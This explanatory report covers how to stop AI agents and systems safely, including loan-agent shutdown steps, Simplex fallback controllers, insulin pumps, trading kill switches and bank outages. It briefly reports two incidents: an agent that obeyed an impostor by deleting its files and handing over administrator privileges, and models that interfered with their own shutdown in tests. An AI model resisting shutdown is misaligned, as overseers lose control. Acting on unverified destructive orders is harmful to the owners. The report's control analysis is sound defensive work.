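Perez compares stopping AI with stopping three older kinds of machine, the simplest of which is an escalator. Anyone can see that a rider is trapped and may press the red button, which stops the steps at once. The jolt can injure other riders, but stopping is generally safer than letting the escalator run.

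Operators can't safely stop a chemical plant by just cutting the power, because it holds materials that are hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. The reaction may run out of control or release toxic gas, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order.

When a train stops, the danger comes from other trains. Under an 1898 rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosives to the rail, so that the driver of the next train would hear them go off and brake.

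Perez's fourth kind is the AI agent. Its work may be spread across a model, several tools, a cloud service and other companies' systems, so stopping one of them can leave the rest running.

A single stop button would suit a hospital's note-drafting tool but not a closed-loop insulin pump, which must keep delivering some insulin after its algorithm stops. A bank's loan agent can have the problems of the plant, the railway and the distributed agent at once, because it may be halfway through a transaction, other systems may be waiting for its output, and instructions it has already sent may still be running elsewhere.

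### Stopping a loan agent halfway

In an invented example, a bank's agent helps customers replace an expensive loan from another lender. It first records that the customer owes the bank £10,000, then sends £10,000 to the old lender. The bank stops the agent between these two actions, so the customer now owes £10,000 to each lender.

| Step | What the bank does | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
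| Trigger | Checks that the order to stop comes from a genuine alarm or an authorised person | A stranger shuts down the service |
| Block new work | Diverts new applications and cancels the agent's scheduled tasks | More customers end up with half-finished loans |
| Finish or freeze open work | Sends the £10,000, or suspends the new debt | The customer pays interest on both loans |
| Withdraw credentials | Cancels the passwords and digital keys that the agent uses | A forgotten task sends money later |
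| Hand over state | Gives staff a list of what the agent has done in each open case | An employee starts again and records the debt twice |
| Start the fallback | Has loan officers take the urgent applications | Customers miss deadlines |
| Tell users | Warns the customer that the old loan is still open | The customer stops paying the old lender |
| Keep logs | Saves the agent's records and the model version | Nobody can tell which cases to check |
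| Find decisions to reverse | Looks for earlier loans with the same fault | Wrong debts stay on customers' records |
| Test | Runs the failed cases through the repaired agent | The fault returns |
| Restart in stages | Gives the agent a few applications at first | Any remaining fault affects everyone |

The order of these steps can change. If a fraudster may be steering the agent, the bank should withdraw the agent's credentials first. The fallback also has to be ready before the bank diverts any applications to it.

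An AI system should verify who is ordering a shutdown, because some agents obey too readily. Perez mentions one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The bank should decide whether to finish or freeze the loan based on why it is stopping the agent. Before a planned update, the agent can take a few more seconds to send the payment. If the agent may have picked the wrong lender, the bank should freeze the case. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that reduces the number of half-finished cases by making a group of linked actions permanent only when the whole group can go ahead. For example, the loan agent could record the debt as provisional until it has sent the payment.

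A language model can't send money by itself. It writes a request, and ordinary software with access to the account carries it out. Perez points out that the bank can stop the agent by withdrawing that software's credentials, whatever the model writes. Shutting down an AI system should not depend on its cooperation, because in tests some models have interfered with their own shutdown.

A stopped system can still be dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters switched it off, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Software can have similar hidden dependencies. Suppose the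 loan agent's program also renews the bank's hold on suspicious payments every hour. If someone switches the program off, the holds expire and the payments go through.

Customers also need to know what is happening. When smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. The doors stayed shut, and about 13 people climbed out onto the track. A bank customer who hears nothing may do something less dangerous but still harmful, such as applying for the same loan again.

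### Undoing what the agent did

Anyone finishing or reversing a case must first know how far the agent got. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each of an agent's actions as pending before it starts and as completed when it ends. If the stop comes while the £10,000 payment is pending, the log can't show whether the money left. An employee who assumes it didn't may pay the old lender twice. The employee should check the payment system first. If every payment has a unique reference, that system can also reject a duplicate.

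When an action fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another way to do it. If neither works, it reverses the earlier actions, starting with the latest, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. For example, a bank may have lowered a customer's credit-card limit because of a new debt. If it cancels the debt without restoring the limit, the limit stays low for no reason. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that refuses any reversal that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one. The system also records each reversal as a new entry and deletes nothing, so an investigator can still see the original mistake.

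On complex problems, Perera and colleagues' method was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than leading methods that leave recovery to a language model, measured by both time and the amount of text processed. They tested it on simulated tasks, not in a working bank. It also makes the risky assumption that an action had no effect if the software can't find a way to reverse it. A bank would be safer assuming the action did have an effect, since it may be permanent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes recording in advance whether each kind of action is reversible and which action would undo it.

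Some actions can be only partly undone. In a travel booking described in *Atomix*, the agent can get a refund for the flight, but cancelling the hotel costs a fee and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a step is irreversible, the user is owed a decision. If the loan agent has paid the wrong lender and the lender won't return the money, someone at the bank must decide who bears the loss. The paper adds that making the other steps very easy to undo changes how people treat the irreversible ones. They may, for instance, get used to approving actions without much thought.

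The agent also needs permission to undo its actions, which conflicts with withdrawing its credentials. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that the digital pass that lets an agent take an action should include the means of reversing it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that any policy that allows an action should allow its reversal. But a fraudster who controls the agent could then cancel genuine loans, so it seems safer to give permission to reverse actions to a separate program. Current software falls further short of the *Five-Plane* design on reversal than on anything else, and reversal is harder still when several agents are changing the same records.

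### A simple controller behind a complex one

Some systems have to keep acting during a stop. In the 1990s Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for such systems called *Simplex*. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple one, which engineers can verify much more thoroughly, as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. The design suits AI because engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the AI.

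The monitor has to act early. Suppose an AI controls a patient's insulin, and all the simple controller can do is stop the delivery. Insulin already in the body will keep lowering the patient's blood glucose by 0.1 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) a minute for another 30 minutes. To keep it from falling below 3.9, the monitor has to switch at

3.9 + (30 × 0.1) = 6.9 mmol/L

If an automated insulin system waits to stop the insulin until the glucose reading is 4.5 mmol/L, which is still healthy, glucose will fall to a dangerous 1.5. These numbers are invented, but real systems also take the rate of change into account. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* describes a trial whose safety rules stop the insulin at 4.3 mmol/L or below, and whenever glucose is falling rapidly.

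Simplex needs a simple, safe fallback and a reliable way to recognise danger. Glucose control has both, but no simple program can take over reading chest scans, so a hospital has to fall back on radiologists. In the opinion article *Mission-Critical AI*, Sardana (2026) recommends that AI systems return to fixed logic or human control when their confidence drops. A faulty model's confidence can stay high, so the monitor should also check something outside the model, such as the patient's glucose.

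### What an insulin pump does when its sensor fails

The monitor and both controllers may depend on the same glucose sensor. If that sensor fails, none of them has a current reading of the patient's glucose, so the pump needs a fallback that works without one.

The international standard for such devices, IEC 60601-1-10, covers many kinds of controllers, including neural networks (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2007). Following a later edition of the standard, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a *fallback mode* as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its automatic control. The guidance mentions manual modes, "open-loop" modes that don't respond to a sensor, and supervisory layers that decide when and how to switch between modes, an arrangement close to Simplex. It recommends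 that manufacturers describe every fallback mode and make sure that users can tell which mode the device is in. The guidance isn't binding and offers no specific recommendations on machine learning.

Closed-loop insulin systems fall back on the *basal rate*, a steady background dose programmed into the pump in advance. In the same closed-loop trial, the pump returns to this rate within 30 minutes of losing the sensor. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* describes another trial in which the pump also does so if the smartphone running the system fails or goes out of range.

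The time limit matters because the last instruction may have been unusual. Suppose a patient's basal rate is one unit an hour, the algorithm raises it to three after a meal, and then the sensor fails. If the pump continues at that rate for 30 minutes, the patient gets one extra unit, but over an eight-hour night the patient gets 16 extra units, which could be fatal.

Stopping insulin altogether would also be dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes can then develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. An Austrian Diabetes Association position paper, *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, explains that returning to the basal rate minimises this risk. But the pump then no longer adjusts the dose when glucose is too high or too low, so the paper recommends frequent glucose checks.

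When an automated insulin system returns to manual mode, it relies on a programmed basal rate, so the fallback works well only if that rate is right. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set rate can leave the patient with persistently high or low glucose after the switch. Some closed-loop systems may hide the error by correcting for it every day, so the patient discovers it only when the automation fails. A bank's old fraud rules can likewise become outdated while a model is used in their place.

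The patient also has to know that the automation has stopped. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* says that this must be very clear, and that it should be possible to stop automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes, for example to change a sensor. *APSec1.0* proposes that the pump send the controller regular messages, called *heartbeats*, and start an emergency mode if the controller doesn't reply. Heartbeats detect a controller that has stopped replying, but not one that replies on time while calculating the wrong dose.

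A fallback can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. In 2024 the FDA announced a recall of a phone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app kept crashing and the phone kept restarting it, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down early. By mid-April the FDA had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. The algorithm that adjusts the insulin runs on the pump, so a crash on the phone should have been harmless, but the algorithm and its fallback, the basal rate, both depend on the pump's battery.

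### Three ways to handle payments without the model

A bank's options when a fraud model fails are easier to compare, because their main costs are in money. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments an hour, and 100 of them (0.1%) are fraudulent, each worth £400. If the model stops, the bank can let every payment through, block every payment, or use fixed rules that catch half the fraud but also block 1% of honest payments. The last two columns assume that blocking an honest payment costs £40, a tenth of the cost of a missed fraud, as in the earlier example.

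| Response | Fraud let through per hour | Honest payments blocked per hour | Total cost per hour | Total cost if fraud rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | £40,000 | 0 | £40,000 | £400,000 |
| Fail closed | £0 | 99,900 | About £4 million | About £4 million |
| Fixed rules | £20,000 | 999 | About £60,000 | About £240,000 |

At the normal level of fraud, letting everything through is the cheapest choice, because the rules save £20,000 in fraud but do about £40,000 of damage to honest customers. But thieves may notice the model is off and commit more fraud. If fraud doubles, the two choices cost about the same, and beyond that the rules are cheaper. The bank can't know in advance how quickly thieves will react, so it has a reason to start the rules early even if they look too expensive at first.

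The answer also depends on the £40 cost of a blocked payment. If that cost is less than about £20, the rules are cheaper from the start than failing open. The bank could lower the cost by holding suspicious payments for a quick check instead of refusing them. But the rules would flag 1,049 payments an hour, so the bank would need 53 analysts, each checking 20 payments an hour.

The bank can also combine the responses, for example by holding every payment for a few minutes while it starts the rules.

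### Circuit breakers and isolation

Software can switch to the rules by itself. A *circuit breaker* counts how often requests to a component fail. For example, a payment system might wait up to two seconds for a fraud score and use the rules if none arrives. If more than half of the last 100 requests have failed, the breaker "opens", and the system sends payments straight to the rules. After 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few requests through to the model as a test. If they succeed, the breaker "closes" and payments go to the model again.

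When a circuit breaker is "open" in the electrical sense, requests no longer reach the model. Whether payments then fail open or closed depends on the fallback. An ordinary breaker counts only errors and delays, so it won't detect silent degradation unless the bank adds other triggers, such as a sudden change in the share of payments the model blocks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the idea to agents, with a breaker that suspends a whole class of them at once. In this design, the breaker can also run the reversing actions without waiting for a person to request them. That would save time, but a false alarm could cancel many good transactions, so a bank might prefer that the breaker only suspend the agents and staff handle the reversals.

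A breaker works better if engineers have also isolated the components by giving each its own computing capacity, credentials and connections. If a customer-service agent and a fraud model share a pool of servers, a rush of customer questions can make the fraud model too slow to use. The Tandem app similarly drained a shared battery. One of Thapa and colleagues' five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure is the time between detecting a problem and containing it. In the fraud example, each extra minute adds 1,667 payments that the bank may have to check.

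### When retries keep a service down

A repaired service can fail again because other programs overload it with repeated requests. Suppose a fraud model can score 150 payments a second and normally receives 100. The payment system waits two seconds for each score and retries up to three times if no score arrives. The model goes down for a minute while requests pile up in a queue.

When the model comes back, it works through the queue in order. Thousands of requests are waiting, and it can clear only 300 in two seconds, so the payment system has given up on each request by the time the model reaches it. Every payment then uses all four of its attempts, and the model receives

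100 × 4 = 400 requests a second

This is far more than the model can handle, so the queue keeps growing. The model runs at full speed but scores no payments in time. It no longer has a fault, but it won't recover unless somebody intervenes.

A common remedy is to wait longer before each new attempt, as Perera and colleagues' software does. This helps after a short fault, because many requests succeed before they need another try. In a long outage, it only spreads the attempts out, and each payment still leads to four attempts, so the bank also needs to limit the total number of retries. If it allows only one retry for every ten new payments, the model receives 110 requests a second and clears the queue in under three minutes. A circuit breaker also helps by sending payments to the rules while the model catches up, and the model can discard expired requests.

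Amazon had a similar problem during its October 2025 outage. Amazon reported that the database was working again at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but that the system that manages its physical servers then had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them. That system recovered about three hours later, after engineers had limited the incoming work and restarted parts of it.

### Restarting in stages

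Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning a stopped system to service, and Perez finds nothing comparable in the rules for AI. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. Perez writes that the return required new software, new pilot training, a review by the regulator, and a list of corrections to every aircraft. The grounding lasted 20 months.

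A bank can adopt the principle that a repaired system must be shown to work before it makes decisions again. It could first run the repaired fraud model on all payments while the rules make the decisions. In the example above, the model would process about 100 fraudulent payments an hour, so once staff have established which payments were fraudulent, the bank could soon tell whether the model was missing too many.

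The bank could then let the model decide 1% of payments, or 1,000 an hour. This quickly shows whether the model works properly with the systems around it. If it is expected to block about ten honest payments an hour and a faulty connection makes it block 50, staff will notice within the hour. The bank can then return that 1% to the rules, which are still handling the other 99%. The trial is a poor test of how much fraud the model misses, because only about one in those 1,000 payments would be fraudulent.

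## How are automated trading and payments halted, and how are they kept going?

Releasing software in stages protects a firm only if someone checks each stage. In July 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, spent several days installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. On 1 August that mistake cost Knight more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

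### Knight Capital

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to track when it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

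The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with this marker started the new function on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

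Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in under a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit either, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

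Engineers searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the marker, so those servers started Power Peg as well. The old code was harmless only while no order carried the marker, so going back to an earlier version, a common remedy for a bad update, spread the fault. A bank that restores last year's fraud model could make a similar mistake if the systems that supply the model's data have changed since.

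### What a kill switch would have changed

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If somebody had disconnected the router after five minutes, the firm might have lost around $50 million, assuming the damage built up evenly. Staff wouldn't have needed to understand the fault first, and could then have looked for it without making it worse.

Knight's engineers would still have needed to know when to use the switch. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting a broker's router also stops genuine orders, so an engineer without clear authority to do it may keep looking for the bug instead.

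A kill switch couldn't have reversed the completed trades. Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, at whatever prices it could get. A switch that cut off the whole firm would have prevented those trades. It would have been better to disconnect the faulty router and leave staff another way to trade.

An automatic limit would have been faster than a person. Knight already had one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their profits or losses passed a set amount, but it had none for the firm as a whole. It had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

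### Four layers of control

The American rule on *pre-trade limits*, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's router failed. It requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set total of credit or capital, as well as orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The limit on the total matters because a faulty program can send many small orders. Ten thousand orders of $1,000 would each pass a limit of $5,000 per order, but together they come to $10 million.

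Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Union also requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, its technical standard on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Cancelling orders would have done little for Knight unless the firm had also stopped its router from sending new ones, because so many of its orders were executed almost immediately.

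The other two layers apply to everyone in the market. *Price bands*, which replaced the single-share pauses introduced after the 2010 Flash Crash, keep trades close to a share's recent price and pause trading in that share if its price stays at the edge of the band. *Market-wide circuit breakers* stop trading in all shares when an index falls too far.

| Control | What sets it off | What it could do about a fault like Knight's |
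|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that breaks a limit on price, size or total exposure | Block the orders within seconds |
| Kill switch | A person or an automatic alarm at the firm | Prevent further trades, but not undo earlier ones |
| Single-share price band | A sharp move in one share | Pause the worst-affected shares |
| Market-wide halt | A large fall in the whole market | Probably nothing, since Knight was buying some shares and selling others |

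The price bands would have done more to protect other investors than to protect Knight. In 37 of the shares, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some people trading at the time got much worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### How the American halts work

American exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

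The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how the exchanges arrived at these figures by trial and error. They introduced halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day, and at first defined the thresholds in points. In January 1997 they set the lower threshold at 350 points, about 5.4% of the index. By October the index had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5% of it, so a smaller percentage fall would halt trading.

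On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the first threshold for halting trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the index had fallen to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the fall hadn't justified any halt. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, but these were too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash, when the Dow fell by about 9%. The present thresholds are a compromise between those of 1997 and the higher ones that replaced them.

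### China's four days

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. After the halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes of trading. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

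The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly, before the second closed the market. The American thresholds of 1997 were also close together, and the Working Group reports a similar explanation for that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two January days, found that the halts increased volatility and delayed the price from adjusting to news. But Chinese shares had been falling sharply since the previous year, and might have dropped a long way that week even without the halts.

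### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

Economists call this rush to sell the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a model in which nobody panics and the market works perfectly. Optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares from pessimistic ones. Without a halt, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth:

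price = (optimists' share of wealth × their valuation) + (pessimists' share of wealth × their valuation)

Once the market closes, the optimists can no longer sell if bad news arrives, and might then be unable to repay their loans. So before it closes, they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. The only buyers left are the pessimists, so the price drops to what the pessimists think the shares are worth, even if there are few of them.

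Suppose that optimists value a share at £100 and pessimists value it at £90. If optimists hold half the wealth, the price is normally £95, and a halt lowers it by £5 to £90. If they hold 80%, the price is normally £98, and a halt lowers it by £8 to £90. A halt therefore lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth. Optimists who expect a halt also sell early to avoid the rush, which makes the halt more likely.

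The model implies that regulators will underestimate how often a new circuit breaker will stop the market if they choose its threshold by counting how often prices fell that far before the circuit breaker existed. But in the model, a circuit breaker also makes the very largest daily price swings less common. The model's closure lasts for the rest of the day, so it resembles China's 7% rule more than a 15-minute pause.

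The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), tests the predictions on real prices. The researchers used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As it got closer, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and people traded more, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This fits the model but isn't conclusive on its own, because a market only gets close to a threshold by falling, and falling markets are usually volatile anyway.

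### The evidence for halts

The best evidence for trading halts comes from March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 led to four halts in ten days, each triggered by a 7% fall in the S&P 500. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied them at the SEC's request. It found that prices became less volatile after each halt, and that every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending.

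It also found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Its main argument was that the index kept falling after each halt but never reached 13%, with lows of between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close. That is some evidence against a magnet effect at 13%, but little evidence about 7%, because an effect there would depend on how people traded before the halt. Better evidence about 7% comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then started to rise.

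Other researchers described the last minutes before the halts differently. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reported that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices fell sharply, and faster as they neared the threshold. Both may be right, since prices can fall faster when buyers hold back, even if nobody is rushing to sell.

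The four halts are also a poor test. Three came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after one second, so investors had little time to react to an approaching halt. The fourth, on 18 March, followed a gradual fall in the index over about two hours. No one can observe what would have happened without the halts, but Hui Chen, who led the work on the model, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly and thinks it would probably have coped.

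Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending one share may not improve trading in that share, but can keep poor trading conditions from spreading to others when the market is falling. In the 2024 version of the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on how much they trade to share risk, which a halt prevents, and how much they speculate irrationally.

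### Firms that need to trade

A halt is hardest on a firm that has to raise money. The fund in the earlier example had to sell £6 million of shares to satisfy its lender. If the share market closes and the lender still wants payment, the fund has to sell something else, such as government bonds. Several hundred funds in the same position could push down bond prices, and the halt would then move the fire sale to another market.

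A firm may also need to *hedge*, which means making a trade that gains if its other holdings lose. A bank that has promised to buy a client's shares at today's price would normally sell futures to protect itself, but while trading is halted it carries the whole risk. The exchanges have partly dealt with this. CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits* explains that since October 2020 S&P 500 futures have reopened ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so firms can hedge five minutes before share trading resumes. The futures price also gives everyone an idea of where shares should start.

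### A kill switch for faulty AI

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She listed this among the safeguards that the Bank of England's simulation work could explore, but didn't propose introducing it. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* notes that in January MPs accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

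An American-style halt would already stop AI traders, along with everyone else, if they pushed the index down by 7%. A new switch would be useful mainly when faulty programs do damage without causing a large fall in the index, for example by driving prices up or by disrupting a few dozen shares, as Knight did.

Regulators would then need a trigger other than the index. Chen recommends looking for direct signs of disorder, and one might be the "hot-potato" trading seen in the Flash Crash. Investors would find such a trigger harder to predict than a 7% fall, which might weaken the magnet effect. But if they can't tell when the market will close, they may be reluctant to buy on any bad day. *Breaking news*, a study of S&P 500 futures, describes a similar trade-off, in which simple halt rules are easy to understand but stop prices from adjusting to news as it arrives.

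Another option is to switch off only the AI traders. Regulators would need to know which orders came from them. RTS 6 helps by requiring firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, but this doesn't show which algorithms are faulty. Stopping all of them would also remove buyers, as in 2010, and the price could fall further. To stop only the faulty ones, the regulator would have to find them quickly. Knight's engineers failed to find a fault in their own software in 45 minutes, three times the length of a 15-minute halt.

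### When payments stop

A market can close for 15 minutes with limited harm because it closes for everyone at once and already closes every night. Stopping a bank's payments can do more harm because people need to pay for things at all hours, and the bank's customers still owe their rent during the outage.

British MPs asked nine banks and building societies how often their IT had failed. Between January 2023 and February 2025, the nine had at least 158 failures lasting 803 hours in total, or about five hours each, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025). The 33 days in the headline is the total for all nine institutions. On average, each institution had failures about 0.5% of the time.

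The effect of an outage also depends on its date, which an average doesn't show. The count leaves out two outages in early 2025, at Barclays and Lloyds, which fell on payday for many people and left customers unable to pay staff and bills, as the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* reports. During the Barclays outage, 56% of online payments failed, and the bank expected to pay £5 million to £7.5 million in compensation, according to Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025).

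These were general IT failures, not AI failures. The two most common causes were problems at outside suppliers and planned system changes, according to ICAEW's *Resilience of banking*. A bank that adds AI models to its payment system will probably have more of both, since it will often rent the models from suppliers and have to update them.

The Bank of England doesn't consider a single outage at one bank a threat to financial stability in itself, but thinks that a failure at a very important bank, or at several banks at once, could be (Regulation Tomorrow, *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs*, 2025). Breeden now wants authorities to treat simultaneous failures as more likely. She points out that deposit insurance lets customers get their savings if a bank runs out of money, but nothing similar helps them if the bank's computers don't work.

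### Separate systems and bare metal

The separate fail-over system that Breeden has suggested will fail along with the main one if both receive the same faulty update. A bank could protect itself by keeping the second system on the previous version for a week after each change. It would have to make sure that the old version could still process the new data correctly, which the old version in Knight's rollback failed to do.

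The second system also needs an up-to-date record of customers' balances. If the bank copies every transaction across immediately, it copies wrong entries too. If it copies them once an hour, it can go back to a clean record but may lose the most recent transactions. At ten transfers a second, staff would have to reconstruct up to 36,000 transfers from other banks' records.

Breeden also suggests that banks should be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed. A bank might need to do this after a cyber-attack, because an intruder who had hidden a way back into the old system could return once it was running again. The bank would have to store clean copies of its software and data where the intruder couldn't reach them.

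Rebuilding is slow. In an invented example, a bank has to restore 500 terabytes of data over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. Copying alone takes

500,000 ÷ 1.25 = 400,000 seconds

or more than four and a half days. The bank should therefore restore balances and basic payments first and leave old statements and marketing records until later.

### Ukraine's Power Banking

Customers can't wait four days for cash. Breeden gave Power Banking as an example of banks covering for one another. Ukraine set it up in 2022, when Russian missile attacks were cutting off the country's electricity.

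The National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU-Initiated Joint Banking Network POWER BANKING Has Been Created* describes a network that began with all 14 of the country's most important banks and more than 1,000 branches. The branches have their own power supply, backup communications, extra staff and more cash. In a blackout they offer a short list of urgent services, such as withdrawals, payments and currency exchange. People can also withdraw more than usual from the cash machines of any bank in the network.

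In one month the banks added 640 branches to the Power Banking network, bringing it to 40% of all branches outside the war zone, according to the National Bank of Ukraine's *40% of Bank Branches Are Ready to Provide Financial Services to Clients*. By October 2025 the network had 2,396 branches. After a blackout in the city of Chernihiv that month, all 33 of its Power Banking branches were working, as Interfax-Ukraine's *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv* (2025) reports, citing the central bank's governor.

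A blackout is an easier problem than the one Breeden has in mind. If a branch loses power but its bank's central computers are still running, another bank's cash machine can use them to check whether the customer has enough money. That check is impossible if an attack or a faulty update has disabled the central computers.

The other banks could instead agree to pay out a small fixed amount without checking balances. If the failed bank had five million customers and each could withdraw £100 a day, the other banks would be lending up to £500 million a day. If customers with empty accounts withdrew 1% of that and never repaid it, the loss would be £5 million a day, and the banks would have to agree beforehand who would bear it. They could reduce the loss by giving one another a copy of customers' balances every night, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

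## Can staff take over when the AI is gone?

Ukraine's Power Banking branches have extra staff as well as generators, because someone still has to serve customers in a blackout. Many fallback plans for AI also rely on people. These plans work only if staff notice that something is wrong, can still do the job themselves, and have enough people to keep up.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A nurse might treat a patient because of a false alert or, when no alert appears, miss a patient who is getting worse.

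In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

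Training staff to use AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) let trained doctors choose whether to consult a language model's advice. Doctors offered advice with deliberate errors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, compared with about 85% for those offered error-free advice.

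The benefit of a language model's good advice can still outweigh the harm from its bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. Doctors accepted the model's correction 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

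These figures give a rough idea of how accurate the model has to be. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, and its mistakes fall evenly on questions the doctors find easy and hard, the gains and losses balance when

0.292 × 0.643 × a = 0.708 × 0.354 × (1 − a)

or at about 57%. Above that, doctors do better with the model than without it. If a fault pushes its accuracy below 57% and nobody notices, they would do better with no model at all.

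The balance changed when the model cited a source.

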